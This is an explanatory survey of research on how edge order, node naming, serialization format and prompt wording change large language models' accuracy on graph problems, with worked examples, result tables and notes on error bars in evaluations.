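# How graph format, prompt wording and noise change what large language models get right on graph problems

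## Graphs written as text, and what counts as brittleness

A graph is a set of nodes and a set of edges, each joining a pair of nodes. Road maps, friendship networks, molecules and citation records can all be described this way. A good part of computer science consists of questions about graphs, such as whether a route exists, how short it can be, and which node has the most connections. A large language model (LLM) takes in text and produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, so someone has to write a graph out as text before asking the model about it. There are many ways to do this, and since 2023 researchers have been measuring how much the choice matters.

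The definitions in this section use a small graph with five nodes, numbered 0 to 4, and four edges: 0-1, 1-2, 2-3 and 1-3. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 form a triangle, node 0 is joined only to node 1, and node 4 has no edges. The edges have no direction, so 0-1 and 1-0 are the same edge, and they have no weights (numbers attached to edges, such as distances). A node's degree is the number of edges that touch it: 3 for node 1, 2 for nodes 2 and 3, 1 for node 0 and 0 for node 4. A path is a sequence of nodes in which an edge joins each node to the next. The shortest path from 0 to 3 goes through 1 and has length 2. Two nodes are connected if a path links them, and a graph is connected if every pair of its nodes is connected. This graph is not connected, because no path reaches node 4. It contains the cycle 1-2-3-1, where a cycle is a path that returns to its start without reusing an edge.

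### What a benchmark asks

Most graph benchmarks for LLMs are easy to make. A program generates a random graph, a template turns it into text and adds a question, graph software computes the right answer, and a script checks the model's reply against it. In *Talk Like a Graph*, Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi (2023) built the GraphQA benchmark from graphs of 5 to 20 nodes, using the Python library NetworkX both to generate the graphs and to solve the problems. Many of the graphs came from the Erdős–Rényi model, which joins every possible pair of nodes with the same probability. The tasks are simple and include checking whether an edge exists, finding a node's degree, counting the edges, listing a node's neighbours and checking whether the graph has a cycle.

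A question about the five-node graph might give its edges and ask for the neighbours of node 1. The correct answer is 0, 2 and 3. Under exact match, a reply that leaves out node 3 scores zero, the same as a nonsense reply.

Some test graphs come from real data. *GPT4Graph* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2023) used pieces of roughly 10 to 20 nodes cut from citation networks, and its questions included the diameter, which is the length of the longest of the shortest paths between nodes.

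A prompt, the text given to the model, can contain more than a graph and a question. An experimenter can include no worked examples (zero-shot prompting) or one (one-shot prompting), and can also ask for a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning the model writes before its answer. Fatemi and colleagues separate these choices from the graph text with the formula $A = f(g(G), q(Q))$, where $f$ is the model, $g$ turns the graph $G$ into text, $q$ phrases the question $Q$, and $A$ is the answer. An experimenter can change either $g$ or $q$ while holding the other fixed. Changing both at once makes it hard to tell which one affected the score.

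Raw accuracy is also hard to interpret without a baseline. In GraphQA's main cycle test, about 82% of the graphs contained a cycle, so always answering "yes" would have been right about 82% of the time. PaLM 62B, the Google model in that experiment, averaged 76% zero-shot.

### One graph, 23,040 edge lists

A serialization is the whole text that represents a graph in a prompt. Three data structures account for most of them. An edge list gives all the connected pairs, an adjacency list gives each node with its neighbours, and an adjacency matrix gives a 1 or a 0 for every pair. Here is the example graph in each, followed by a version in JSON, a common format for exchanging data between programs:

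```
Edge list
(0, 1), (1, 2), (2, 3), (1, 3)

Adjacency list
0: 1
1: 0, 2, 3
2: 1, 3
3: 1, 2
4: no neighbours

Adjacency matrix (rows and columns in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4)
0 1 0 0 0
1 0 1 1 0
0 1 0 1 0
0 1 1 0 0
0 0 0 0 0

JSON
{"nodes": [0, 1, 2, 3, 4],
 "edges": [[0, 1], [1, 2], [2, 3], [1, 3]]}
```

The JSON version is an edge list in different syntax, plus a list of nodes. The node list matters because node 4 has no edges and so doesn't appear in the bare edge list. Anyone counting nodes from the four pairs would correctly get four, so a study that compared the bare list with the matrix would be comparing two different graphs. GraphQA's prompts avoid this problem by naming all the nodes before giving any edges.

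The matrix marks each absent edge with a zero, while the two lists leave the reader to infer it from its omission. When Fatemi and colleagues asked for all the nodes *not* joined to a given node, zero-shot accuracy was 0.5%. They attribute this to serializations that state only which nodes are connected. That explanation is plausible, but the correct answer is also often a long list, which is hard to get exactly right.

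(A warning for anyone who goes on to read that work: its "adjacency" format is what most people call an edge list, and its "incident" format is an adjacency list.)

The names 0 to 4 mean nothing, and relabelling swaps them for others without changing which nodes are connected. Suppose 0 becomes 3, 1 becomes 0, 2 becomes 4, 3 becomes 1 and 4 becomes 2:

```
Edge list
(3, 0), (0, 4), (4, 1), (0, 1)

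Adjacency matrix
0 1 0 1 1
1 0 0 0 1
0 0 0 0 0
1 0 0 0 0
1 1 0 0 0
```

Twelve of the 25 entries in the matrix have changed, but the graph is still a triangle with one node attached to it and one isolated node. The nodes in the question must be relabeled too, so "How far is it from 0 to 3?" becomes "How far is it from 3 to 1?", and the answer is still 2.

This five-node graph can be written as 23,040 different edge lists, even with the punctuation fixed. There are 5! = 120 ways to assign the five names, but nodes 2 and 3 play identical roles, so swapping their names gives the same set of edges and only 60 labellings are distinct. For each labelling, the four edges can appear in 4! = 24 orders and each edge can have either endpoint first, which multiplies the count by 2⁴ = 16 and gives 384 edge lists. An adjacency list has 2,880 versions per labelling, because both the lines and the neighbours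 within a line can be reordered. A matrix with its rows in numerical order has exactly one version per labelling.

### What a graph neural network guarantees

*Detecting Differences Is Not Understanding Structure* (Thushalika, Kishanthan and Hevapathige, 2026) uses the standard term for this sameness, isomorphism. Two graphs are isomorphic if some one-to-one matching of their nodes preserves every edge and every non-edge. The example and its relabelled copy are isomorphic because relabelling only renames the nodes.

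In matrix terms, relabelling turns the adjacency matrix $A$ into $PAP^\top$. The matrix $P$ is a permutation matrix, with exactly one 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by $P$ on the left reorders the rows, and multiplying by its transpose $P^\top$ on the right reorders the columns to match. A function $f$ that returns one answer for the whole graph is permutation invariant if, for every $P$,

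$$f(PAP^\top) = f(A).$$

The number of edges in a graph is invariant because it stays the same when the nodes are relabelled. The answer to "Which node has the highest degree?" should instead be equivariant, meaning that it changes along with the labels. If node 1 has the highest degree and is relabelled as node 0, the correct answer changes from node 1 to node 0.

Graph neural networks, which are machine-learning models designed for graphs, have these properties built in. Veličković (2023) explains how in *Everything is Connected*. Each node starts with some numbers, which the network updates by combining them with an aggregate of the neighbours' numbers. The aggregate has to be a function such as a sum, an average or a maximum, which gives the same result in any order. For an answer about the whole graph, the network pools all the nodes in a way that also doesn't depend on their order.

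The example shows why this works. If every node starts at 1 and then adds up its neighbours' values, nodes 0 to 4 get 1, 3, 2, 2 and 0, which are their degrees. The total is 8, twice the number of edges. After the relabelling, the values are 3, 2, 0, 1 and 2, but the total is still 8, as it would be under any relabelling.

This guarantees consistent answers but not correct ones, since a program that answers "7" to everything is perfectly invariant. The same constraint also limits what graph networks can do. Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lost in Serialization* that the most common kind of graph network can fail at tasks as simple as counting cycles.

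An LLM is not guaranteed to give the same answer when a graph's edges are listed in a different order, because its computation depends on the order of its input. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) traces this dependence to two components. Positional encodings mark each token's position, and a causal mask lets each token draw only on the tokens before it. Earlier work had proved that the mask alone is enough to recover the order of the input. So `(0, 1), (1, 2)` and `(1, 2), (0, 1)` lead to different computations inside the model, though these may well produce the same answer.

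Egressy and Stühmer rebuilt both components so that the order of items in a set provably cannot affect the output, and they suggest a graph's edges as one possible use. This would deal with shuffled edges but not with relabelled nodes, because the token "3" is still a different input from the token "0". An ordinary LLM can learn to treat equivalent texts alike, and a big enough network could in principle do so almost perfectly. We have to test a given model to find out whether it has learned this.

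### Same problem, harder problem

Herbst and colleagues divide a graph's serialization into three parts, which lets researchers specify what changed between two prompts. All three can vary without changing the graph. Node labels are the names of the nodes. Computational structure is the data structure and the order of its entries. Syntax is the surface style; for example, the same edge list can be written as plain text, as JSON, or as a few lines of Python that would build the graph.

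A model is brittle when its correctness changes even though the problem and its answer stay the same. For example, a model is brittle if its accuracy falls when someone shuffles the edge list, because the shuffled list describes the same graph. A drop in accuracy as graphs grow from 5 nodes to 20 is not brittleness, because larger graphs are harder for people too. A 20-node graph has 190 possible pairs of nodes to keep track of, while a 5-node graph has 10.

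Not all brittleness is equally serious. Herbst and colleagues make this point by asking what a correct procedure would have to do with each text. To find a node's degree in an adjacency list, the procedure only has to read one line. In a shuffled edge list, it has to go through every pair and pick out the ones that contain the node, or else sort the list first. Their example graph, which has 19 nodes, needs 33 pairs as an edge list and 361 digits as a matrix. In conventional software, a poor data structure makes the program slower but doesn't make its answers wrong. A model that works through a longer procedure token by token has more chances to make a mistake, so a moderate gap in accuracy between sorted and shuffled lists is unsurprising, even if it still counts as brittleness.

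Relabelling the nodes doesn't change the number of steps in the procedure, so a consistent accuracy gap between two labellings needs another explanation. One possible explanation is a leak in the benchmark. If the generator always gives the highest number to the answer node, a model can score well by naming the highest-numbered node. Random relabelling will expose the leak, because the accuracy that came from this shortcut rather than from graph reasoning will disappear.

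### Measuring it

The obvious measure is the accuracy gap: run the same items in two formats and subtract. Thushalika and colleagues showed models 400 graphs, each paired with a relabelled copy of itself, and asked whether the two were isomorphic. With a prompt that explained the concept and warned that names are arbitrary, Llama 3.3 70B said yes to 39.2% of the pairs when the edges came as parallel lists of sources and targets, and to 4.5% when they came as matrices. That is a gap of almost 35 points between two descriptions of the same graphs. (The prompt asked for a label only, with no written reasoning.)

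A model can have a small accuracy gap between two formats and still get different items right in each. Suppose it scores 80% on the same 100 items in both formats. It might get the same 80 items right both times, or it might miss 20 items in one format and a completely different 20 in the other, leaving only 60 right in both. The accuracy gap is zero either way, so an experimenter has to compare results item by item to tell the two cases apart.

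The difference can be large. Egressy and Stühmer trained a small model, Gemma 2B, on multiple-choice science questions and tested every ordering of the answer options. Average accuracy was 55.2%, but the model got only 23.7% of questions right under *every* ordering. The average estimates how often a user with an arbitrary ordering gets a correct answer, and the lower figure shows how much of that accuracy is robust to reordering, which should not affect the answer. Testing more orderings can reduce the lower figure but never raise it, so it can be interpreted only alongside the number of orderings tested.

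Consistency has to be read together with accuracy, because a model can give the same wrong answer in every format. In the isomorphism study, Gemini 2.5 Flash was highly consistent across formats because it called almost every pair non-isomorphic. It scored 100% on pairs that differed and at most 0.2% on relabelled copies. Thushalika and colleagues concede that they did not test pairs of identical texts, so they cannot tell whether the model has trouble with relabelling or a bias towards one answer.

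Scores also vary by chance, because a benchmark is only a sample of the items its generator could have produced. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual formula for items scored right or wrong. With accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent items, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. At 50% accuracy on 100 items, the standard error is 5 points, so the margin is about 10 points each way. Shrinking it to 3 points would take more than a thousand items. Many format comparisons use 100 graphs per task, and a 5-point difference on one such task is weak evidence that the formats differ.

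Even that margin is a little too narrow. In simulations for *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found that 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time at 100 items. The formula fails at the extremes, giving a margin of zero when a model gets everything wrong. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from 0 to about 1% for 0 correct out of 400.

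Comparisons between formats have one advantage, in that both formats use the same graphs, so Miller advises analysing the difference on each item instead of comparing two overall scores. Say a model gets 80 of 100 items right in one format and 70 in the other. If the 70 are all among the 80, the 10-point gap has a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 16 points and is probably real. If 25 items are right only in the first format and 15 only in the second, the gap is still 10 points, but the interval runs from about −2 to 22. Published averages can't distinguish these cases, which is one reason *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) builds its whole analysis on a table of results for each item.

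Extra relabellings add less certainty than they seem to. Ten relabellings of each of 100 graphs produce 1,000 answers, but there are still only 100 graphs, and one that is hard under one labelling is likely to be hard under the next. Miller found that allowing for this kind of grouping made the standard error on one reading benchmark about three times larger. The model can also add noise, because most LLMs pick their tokens partly at random and can answer the same prompt correctly on one run and incorrectly on another. Herbst and colleagues switched this randomness off. Where it stays on, a study of formats needs to run the identical prompt more than once, because if a model's answers differ between identical runs on 10% of items, they will appear to differ across formats at least that often.

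## Edge order and node names

Shuffling the edge list or renaming the nodes barely changes a graph prompt, but it can shift accuracy by 20 points or more. Some of that shift occurs because a good edge order gives the model part of the solution, and the largest effects come from models that are small or several years old.

### Ordering the edges

*Can Graph Descriptive Order Affect Solving Graph Problems with LLMs?* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared randomly ordered edge lists with lists in four deliberate orders. Breadth-first search lists all of one node's edges, then all the edges of its neighbours, and so on outwards. Depth-first search follows a single path as far as it can before backing up. The other two orders start with the edges of the most important nodes, as measured either by PageRank, a score first developed for ranking web pages, or by a personalised version that favours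 nodes relevant to the task.

Take six nodes in a ring, 0-1-3-5-4-2 and back to 0:

```
Random         (3, 5), (0, 2), (4, 5), (0, 1), (2, 4), (1, 3)
Breadth-first  (0, 1), (0, 2), (1, 3), (2, 4), (3, 5), (4, 5)
Depth-first    (0, 1), (1, 3), (3, 5), (5, 4), (4, 2), (2, 0)
```

(PageRank is no help here, because every node in a ring gets the same score.)

Their default model was GPT-3.5 in its June 2023 version. Five of the six problems used random graphs. Two were yes/no questions, about whether two nodes are connected and whether the graph has a cycle. The other three asked for a Hamilton path (one that visits every node exactly once), a shortest path in a weighted graph, and a topological sort (an ordering of a directed graph's nodes in which every edge points forwards). This table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five prompt styles:

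| Problem | Random | Breadth-first | Depth-first | PageRank | Personalised PageRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | 78.4 | 89.4 | 85.2 | 83.8 | 82.5 |
| Cycle | 64.5 | 72.7 | 67.9 | 69.1 | 67.7 |
| Hamilton path | 31.5 | 42.9 | 52.4 | 37.6 | 37.9 |
| Topological sort | 46.9 | 55.4 | 63.2 | 53.1 | 54.9 |
| Shortest path | 30.1 | 51.3 | 45.4 | 41.2 | 42.9 |

Random order scored lowest every time. The 12.73% improvement the paper reports on cycles is relative, equal to a gain of 8.2 percentage points. The percentages are consistent with 280 questions per prompt style, which gives each a margin of error of up to 6 points. Depth-first order's 3.4-point gain on cycles could therefore be chance, but the 21-point gains on Hamilton paths and shortest paths could not.

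The sixth problem was to guess a paper's subject from the subjects of its neighbours in a real citation network. The gains there were mostly smaller, from 1 to 11 points, and PageRank order was best or joint best on every dataset.

Some of the effect of edge order would apply to any solver, not just a language model. The first numbers of the pairs in the depth-first list are 0, 1, 3, 5, 4, 2, which is a Hamilton path, so a model could answer by copying them. Both search orders also make cycles easier to detect. Each new edge of a connected graph shares a node with an earlier one, so the first edge between two nodes that have both already appeared must close a cycle. That edge is (4, 5) in the breadth-first list and (2, 0) in the depth-first list. This shortcut fails on the random list, where (2, 4) joins two nodes that have already appeared but only links two separate pieces of the ring,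 so the same problem takes more bookkeeping to solve.

Ge and colleagues also considered whether edge order helps only because it overlaps with the answer. For shortest paths, they tried an order that follows the correct path, and accuracy with a chain of thought rose to 78.6%, against 67.5% for breadth-first order and 38.9% for random order. They argue that overlap can't fully explain the gains, because 78.6% is still well short of 100%. This argument is weak, since a model can miss the answer even when the edge order follows it. The breadth-first result is better evidence, because that search started from a random node instead of the one in the question, and accuracy was still 29 points higher than with random order.

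They suggest that the cause is what they call attention bias. A model's attention mechanism relies on position to determine how much each token draws on the others, so it may give some parts of the list too much weight because of where they appear. They did not test this directly. A chain of thought did not make the models much less sensitive to order, and on shortest paths the gap between random and breadth-first order was wider with one (29 points) than in plain zero-shot prompts (15 points).

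It isn't clear how general the effect is. Ge and colleagues saw a similar but weaker pattern in five open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, all from 2023 or 2024. *GraphInsight* (Cao, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested the same search orders on five small open models and found almost no effect. Mistral 7B scored 0.548 out of 1 with or without reordering, and Qwen2 7B dropped from 0.564 to 0.538 with breadth-first order. Most of the questions were about the surroundings of particular nodes, where following long paths matters less. The baseline was also an unprocessed list, which may have been less disordered than a shuffled one.

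Xypolopoulos, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Graph Linearization Methods for Reasoning on Graphs with Large Language Models*, separated the effect of edge order from that of node names. They started with shuffled edges and random node numbers, then listed the edges of high-degree nodes first, and then also renumbered the nodes so that the highest-degree node was always node 0. On small random graphs, Llama 3 8B's average zero-shot accuracy over seven tasks rose from 47.0% to 51.3% to 53.6%. Most of the gain came from one task, finding the highest degree in the graph, where accuracy rose from 9.3% to 25.6% to 39.1% because the prompt leaked which node to count. Without that task, the averages are 53.3%, 55.5% and 56.0%.

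The larger Llama 3 70B gave mixed results on another set of graphs. Ordering by degree, with the names still random, raised its accuracy on node degree from 69.7% to 73.9% but lowered its accuracy on counting nodes from 83.2% to 78.2%.

### Where the edges sit in the text

Edge order may matter because models recall some parts of a long prompt better than others. Earlier work on documents had found that models use information at the beginning and end more reliably than information in the middle. Cao and colleagues built GraphInsight on this pattern, though they assumed it held for each model and did not measure it. They cut the graph into pieces around its high-PageRank nodes and moved the most important pieces to the start and end of the description. For the middle, they added a small lookup table, and a program used it to fetch the edges of any node named in the question.

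Moving the pieces raised Mistral 7B's score on questions about the whole graph from 0.52 to 0.59. On questions about local details, it left the score at 0.564, while adding the lookup table raised it to 0.74. The gain from the table is weak evidence about recall by position, because much of answering a local question is finding the relevant edges, which the program did for the model.

In *Lost-in-Distance*, Firooz, Sanjabi and colleagues (2024) separated the effect of distance between related facts from the effect of their position in the prompt. They used graphs of 1,000 nodes, gave the model the edges of two nodes (about 100 each), and asked how many neighbours the two had in common. They put the shared neighbours at the start, middle or end of each node's list. With edge lists, when the first node's shared neighbours were at the start of the prompt, moving the second node's from the end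 of the prompt to the middle cut accuracy from 40% to 20%, as poor recall of the middle would predict.

But the best arrangement of all put the first group at the end of its list and the second at the start of the next, so that the two sat together in the middle of the prompt, exactly where recall should be worst. Moving the second group from there to the end of the prompt cut accuracy by up to 50%. Firooz and colleagues therefore model accuracy as a product,

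$$F(p_1, p_2) = \gamma\, G(p_1)\, G(p_2)\, H(|p_2 - p_1|),$$

where $G$ is how well the model retrieves a fact at a given position, $H$ is the effect of the distance between the two facts, and $\gamma$ is a scaling constant. They estimated $G$ from a simpler task, checking whether one edge exists. For edge lists, including $H$ reduced the typical prediction error on held-out samples from 22 points to 14.

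The models were GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 3. Their replies in this task averaged about a dozen tokens or fewer, so they were counting shared neighbours without writing out any steps. On a related task that asked for step-by-step reasoning, Llama 3 70B still lost 12% of its accuracy when the shared neighbours were far apart.

### Attention and distance

Loveland, Trivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing and Mitigating Structural Distortion in LLM Attention for Graph Reasoning*, offer a mechanism for the distance effect. They study graphs in which every node carries some text, such as the abstract of a paper in a citation network. Writing the graph out puts the nodes in a line, and if an edge joins nodes $u$ and $v$, its *edge stretch* is the number of tokens between them:

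$$\delta_{u,v} = |p_u - p_v|,$$

where $p_u$ is the position at which the text of $u$ begins.

Stretch matters because of the way many models encode position. For each pair of tokens, attention compares a list of numbers from the current token (the query) with a list from an earlier one (the key), and a higher score means the current token draws more on the earlier one. A method called rotary position embedding, or RoPE, splits both lists into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. Some pairs rotate quickly and others very slowly. If two tokens are close together, their rotations nearly match and the score is almost unaffected. As they move apart, the fast pairs fall out of step and stop contributing, then the slower ones do. Loveland and colleagues derive the share of the original score that survives on average at distance $\delta$:

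$$\bar r(\delta) \approx 1 - \frac{\ln \delta + 0.577}{\ln b}.$$

Here $b$ is a constant that sets the slowest rotation. With $b = 10{,}000$, about 44% survives at 100 tokens and 19% at 1,000.

A clever ordering can shorten the stretches but not remove them. The *bandwidth* of a graph is the largest gap between neighbours under the best possible ordering,

$$B(G) = \min_{\pi} \max_{(u,v) \in E} |\pi(u) - \pi(v)|,$$

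where $\pi(u)$ is the place of node $u$ in the line and $E$ is the set of edges. The six-node ring has bandwidth 2. The order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 never puts neighbours more than two places apart, and a gap of one is impossible because the node at the end of the line has two neighbours and only one adjacent place. A hub with 100 neighbours has bandwidth 50, however anyone arranges them. Doubling either the bandwidth or the length of each node's text costs the worst-placed edge roughly another 7.5 points of its score.

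The formula assumes that the match between query and key is spread evenly over fast and slow pairs, but a trained model could concentrate it in the slow pairs, which barely decay. The definition also fits prompts that describe each node in one place. A bare edge list already puts the two ends of each edge side by side, and a bad order separates edges that share a node. So the theorem doesn't directly explain the GPT-3.5 results, although similar decay could occur over the distance between those edges.

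To test the idea on a real model, Loveland and colleagues took pieces of three citation networks and wrote out each node's label and neighbours. They asked Qwen2.5 3B for the most common label among one node's neighbours. That node's line lists its neighbours, but their labels are on other lines, possibly far away. The further away the neighbours' labels were, the lower they ranked in the model's attention. At the same distance, they ranked lower when the model's answer was wrong. This is a correlation, and it fits the earlier finding in *Attention Mechanisms Perspective* (Guan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) that attention between nodes does not follow the structure of the graph.

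The proposed remedy, Graph-aligned Language Attention (GaLA), is a more direct test because it changes the attention and leaves the prompt alone. It adds a bonus to the score between tokens $i$ and $j$ when they belong to two different nodes $u$ and $v$:

$$\tilde a_{ij} = \frac{\tilde q_i^{\top} \tilde k_j}{\sqrt{d}} + \frac{\lambda_h}{d_G(u, v)}.$$

The first term is the ordinary score, computed from the rotated query $\tilde q_i$ and key $\tilde k_j$, each of length $d$. The second term is a bonus that shrinks as $d_G(u,v)$, the number of steps between the two nodes in the graph, grows. Neighbours get the full bonus $\lambda_h$, and nodes two steps apart get half. The bonus applies only in the first half of the model's layers, and its size varies between attention heads (the units within a layer that each compute their own scores). A short calibration sets these sizes without retraining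 the model.

On the most-common-label task, GaLA raised Ministral 3B's accuracy from 69.3% to 87.9% on the Cora network and Qwen2.5 3B's from 83.3% to 90.4%. The larger Qwen2.5 7B started at 92.4% and reached at most 93.7%. On actual classification, where the model judges a paper's subject from its text, accuracy rose by at most 5.0 points (from 77.5% to 82.5%, for Qwen2.5 3B on PubMed), and Ministral 3B got slightly worse on the Arxiv network. Switching from random to breadth-first order raised accuracy less than GaLA did in most of these tests, and it lowered Ministral 3B's accuracy on Cora by 2 points.

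A long enough chain of thought often did as well as GaLA or better. On Cora's most-common-label task, Qwen2.5 3B scored 94.2% with 512 tokens of reasoning, but the whole test took over 5,000 seconds, compared with about 265 for GaLA. GaLA's gains shrank as models got larger, and the study tested no model above 7 billion parameters. GaLA also needs a separate copy of the graph to compute distances, and a few lines of code could count the labels directly from that copy.

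GaLA reduces the effect of order but does not eliminate it. *Teaching LLMs to See Graphs* (2026) describes a stricter design that restarts the position count at zero for each node, and includes a proof that node order then cannot change the output. Changing the node names can still change the output.

### New names and a new story

*GRAIN* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called GRIT, in which every graph appears in eight versions. Each of four naming schemes is used in both a plain graph question and a realistic story, such as finding a walking route to a hospital. The schemes are ordinary numbering (node 0, node 1), random numbers (server 8392), meaningful names (Knights Market), and a messy mixture that includes strings like "0x9A_err" and more than one name for the same node. Fixed templates insert the graph into the text, so no language model can introduce errors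 at that step.

The first three schemes only rename the nodes. The messy one makes the problem harder because the reader has to work out that two names refer to the same node. The stories can also add irrelevant details, such as one that mentions there are no taxis.

Here are some of the accuracies on shortest-path questions, in percent:

| Model | Form | Ordinary | Random numbers | Meaningful | Messy |
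|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 (reasoning) | plain | 96.6 | 91.5 | 93.2 | 96.7 |
| | story | 86.4 | 94.9 | 91.5 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | plain | 83.3 | 66.7 | 75.0 | 70.0 |
| | story | 71.7 | 76.7 | 68.3 | 65.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | plain | 23.3 | 13.3 | 51.7 | 40.0 |
| | story | 56.7 | 68.3 | 65.0 | 56.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | plain | 60.0 | 40.0 | 51.7 | 51.7 |
| | story | 53.3 | 43.3 | 46.7 | 48.3 |

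The percentages imply about 60 questions per cell, so the margin of error on a mid-range score is around 12 points. Flash-Lite's jump from 13% to 52% is far too big to be noise, but DeepSeek's differences come to five questions or fewer and could easily be noise. No scheme is reliably bad. GPT-5-nano did worst with random numbers in the plain form but best with them in the story form, and Qwen3 4B is the only model in the table that did worst with them in both forms. These models date from 2025 and are newer than most in this literature, but three of the four are small or budget versions.

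GRAIN itself is a method for training a model to cope with such changes. The model reads the question, writes out the graph in a fixed JSON format, and calls ordinary graph software, which computes the answer. Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on worked examples, then used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many responses and training strengthens the ones that score well. A badly formatted response gets a penalty. Any other response earns points for a correct answer plus an *invariance reward*,

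$$s = \frac{|\hat E \cap E|}{|\hat E \cup E|},$$

where $E$ is the set of true edges and $\hat E$ the set the model wrote down. If the model got five edges of the six-node ring right and invented one, it would score 5/7, or 0.71. Before comparing, the training program translates the names in the response back to a standard set, so the same graph earns the same reward under any names. Nothing in the formula compares two versions of a question with each other. The pressure towards invariance comes from training on the same graphs under different names and stories, with the same edges as the target each time.

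On stories and names that were absent from training, GRAIN reached 88.0%, against 73.3% for the same base model with fine-tuning and the software but no reinforcement learning. On familiar material they scored 95.8% and 89.1%, so accuracy fell by 7.8 points with GRAIN and 15.8 without reinforcement learning. In separate tests on familiar stories, where the full method scored 96.8%, removing the invariance reward lowered accuracy to 84.7%, and training without varied names lowered it to 79.2%.

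The reward had its clearest effect on the graphs the model wrote down. With it, 97.3% of them were exactly right, compared with 63.1% without it and 90.2% with fine-tuning alone. A graph with a missing edge can still produce the right shortest path, so rewarding only the answer doesn't penalize such errors. Because software does the calculating, these results show how accurately the model reads a graph from text, not whether it can reason about the graph.

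### Recognising the same graph twice

Besides its 400 relabelled copies, the isomorphism test by Thushalika and colleagues included 400 pairs of graphs that really did differ. In 300 of these pairs the number of nodes or edges was different, so counting was enough. In the other 100 both graphs had the same number of nodes and edges and the same list of degrees. (The six-node ring and two separate triangles are a pair like this, with six nodes, six edges and every degree equal to 2.)

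GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B were right on 91.5% to 100% of the differing pairs, depending on the format and prompt, and on at least 88% even when the degrees matched. But they were right on only 0% to 39.2% of the relabelled copies, so their high scores on differing pairs don't show a good grasp of structure. Averaging the two rates gives 50% to 69%, and always giving the same answer would get 50%.

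A model can do well on pairs of different graphs without comparing the graphs. Their texts always differ, so the rule "if the texts don't match, say no" gives the right answer. The same rule fails on nearly every relabelled copy, because relabelling also changes the text. Proving that two graphs are the same also takes more work than proving that they differ, which requires only one mismatch, such as an extra edge. To prove that they are the same, a correct procedure has to find a matching of all the nodes that preserves every edge. For 20 nodes there are about 2.4 quintillion possible matchings, though checking degrees first rules out most of them.

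The low scores reflect both the difficulty of the problem and a tendency to answer "no", as GPT-4o-mini's results show. With adjacency matrices, a prompt explaining that node names are arbitrary raised its rate of "yes" answers on relabelled copies from 0.5% to 18.0%. The rate also rose from 0% to 8.5% on graphs that really differed, so some of the apparent improvement came from a greater tendency to answer "yes".

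Thushalika and colleagues suggest canonical labelling as a safeguard, in which software renames the nodes by a fixed rule so that every copy of a graph gets the same names. If the edges are also sorted, a graph and its relabelled copy would produce identical text. This would help with any question about a graph whose names carry no meaning, but for isomorphism the software would already have solved the problem.

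## Prompt wording and worked examples: the LLM4DyG tests

*LLM4DyG* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested how changing the instructions, rather than the edge order or node names, affects a model's answers about dynamic graphs, in which each edge has a time. The benchmark first appeared in 2023, and the main model tested was GPT-3.5.

### Nine questions about time

Zhang and colleagues' program generates an Erdős–Rényi graph with N nodes and edge probability p, and gives every edge a random time from 0 to T − 1. By default N is 10, p is 0.3 and T is 5, which gives 13 or 14 edges on average. The prompt lists each edge as a triple, so (0, 1, 2) means that nodes 0 and 1 are linked at time 2. They generated 100 questions per task and setting for each of three random seeds, so a typical accuracy figure is based on 300 answers.

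In three of the nine tasks, the model must give a time: when two nodes are linked ("when link"), when a path first connects them ("when connect"), or when three nodes first form a triangle ("when triadic closure"). In three more, it must say which neighbours a node has at a given time, which neighbours the node gains only from a given time onwards, or whether three nodes ever form a triangle. In the last three, it must check whether a path is chronological (the times along it never decrease), find a chronological path from a given node, or sort the edges by time.

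Here is their example of "when connect":

```
Edges: (1, 2, 0), (0, 1, 1), (2, 3, 2), (3, 4, 4)
When are node 0 and node 3 first connected?
```

At time 0 the only edge is 1-2. Edge 0-1 arrives at time 1, so node 0 can now reach node 2. Edge 2-3 arrives at time 2 and completes the path 0-1-2-3, so the answer is 2.

This only works if edges stay once they appear. The paper's formal definition instead requires every edge on the path to have the same time, and under that rule nodes 0 and 3 never connect. In the question about neighbours at a given time, an edge counts only at its own time. So a model has to work out from the wording of each question whether edges stay.

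### Worked examples and chains of thought

This table gives GPT-3.5's accuracy in percent on ten-node graphs, along with the score for random guessing:

| Task | Guessing | Zero-shot | One-shot | Zero-shot, chain of thought | One-shot, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When link | 3.2 | 2.3 | 33.7 | 1.0 | 10.3 |
| When connect | 20.0 | 73.3 | 77.0 | 58.3 | 76.0 |
| When triadic closure | 20.0 | 68.0 | 73.0 | 70.0 | 80.0 |
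| Neighbours at a time | 0.1 | 36.0 | 34.0 | 32.0 | 27.7 |
| Neighbours from a time on | 0.1 | 4.3 | 15.7 | 4.3 | 13.0 |
| Check triadic closure | 50.0 | 70.7 | 66.7 | 55.0 | 57.7 |
| Check temporal path | 50.0 | 66.0 | 63.7 | 62.3 | 57.7 |
| Find temporal path | 6.7 | 56.3 | 78.3 | 58.0 | 81.3 |
| Sort edges | 0.0 | 33.7 | 29.3 | 44.7 | 24.7 |

One-shot prompts had the best average, at 52.4% against 45.6% for zero-shot, but no style was best on every task. One-shot's lead over zero-shot comes entirely from "when link", "find temporal path" and "neighbours from a time on". The two styles scored about the same on the other six tasks. The margin of error on 300 answers is up to 6 points, so many of the smaller differences could be chance.

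Asking for a chain of thought often lowered accuracy. On the yes/no triangle question, it cut zero-shot accuracy from 70.7% to 55.0%, not far above chance. Zhang and colleagues observe that chains of thought worked best on tasks with more complex concepts or many time points to track. Sorting fits this only partly, since a chain of thought raised accuracy by 11 points without a worked example but lowered it by almost 5 points with one.

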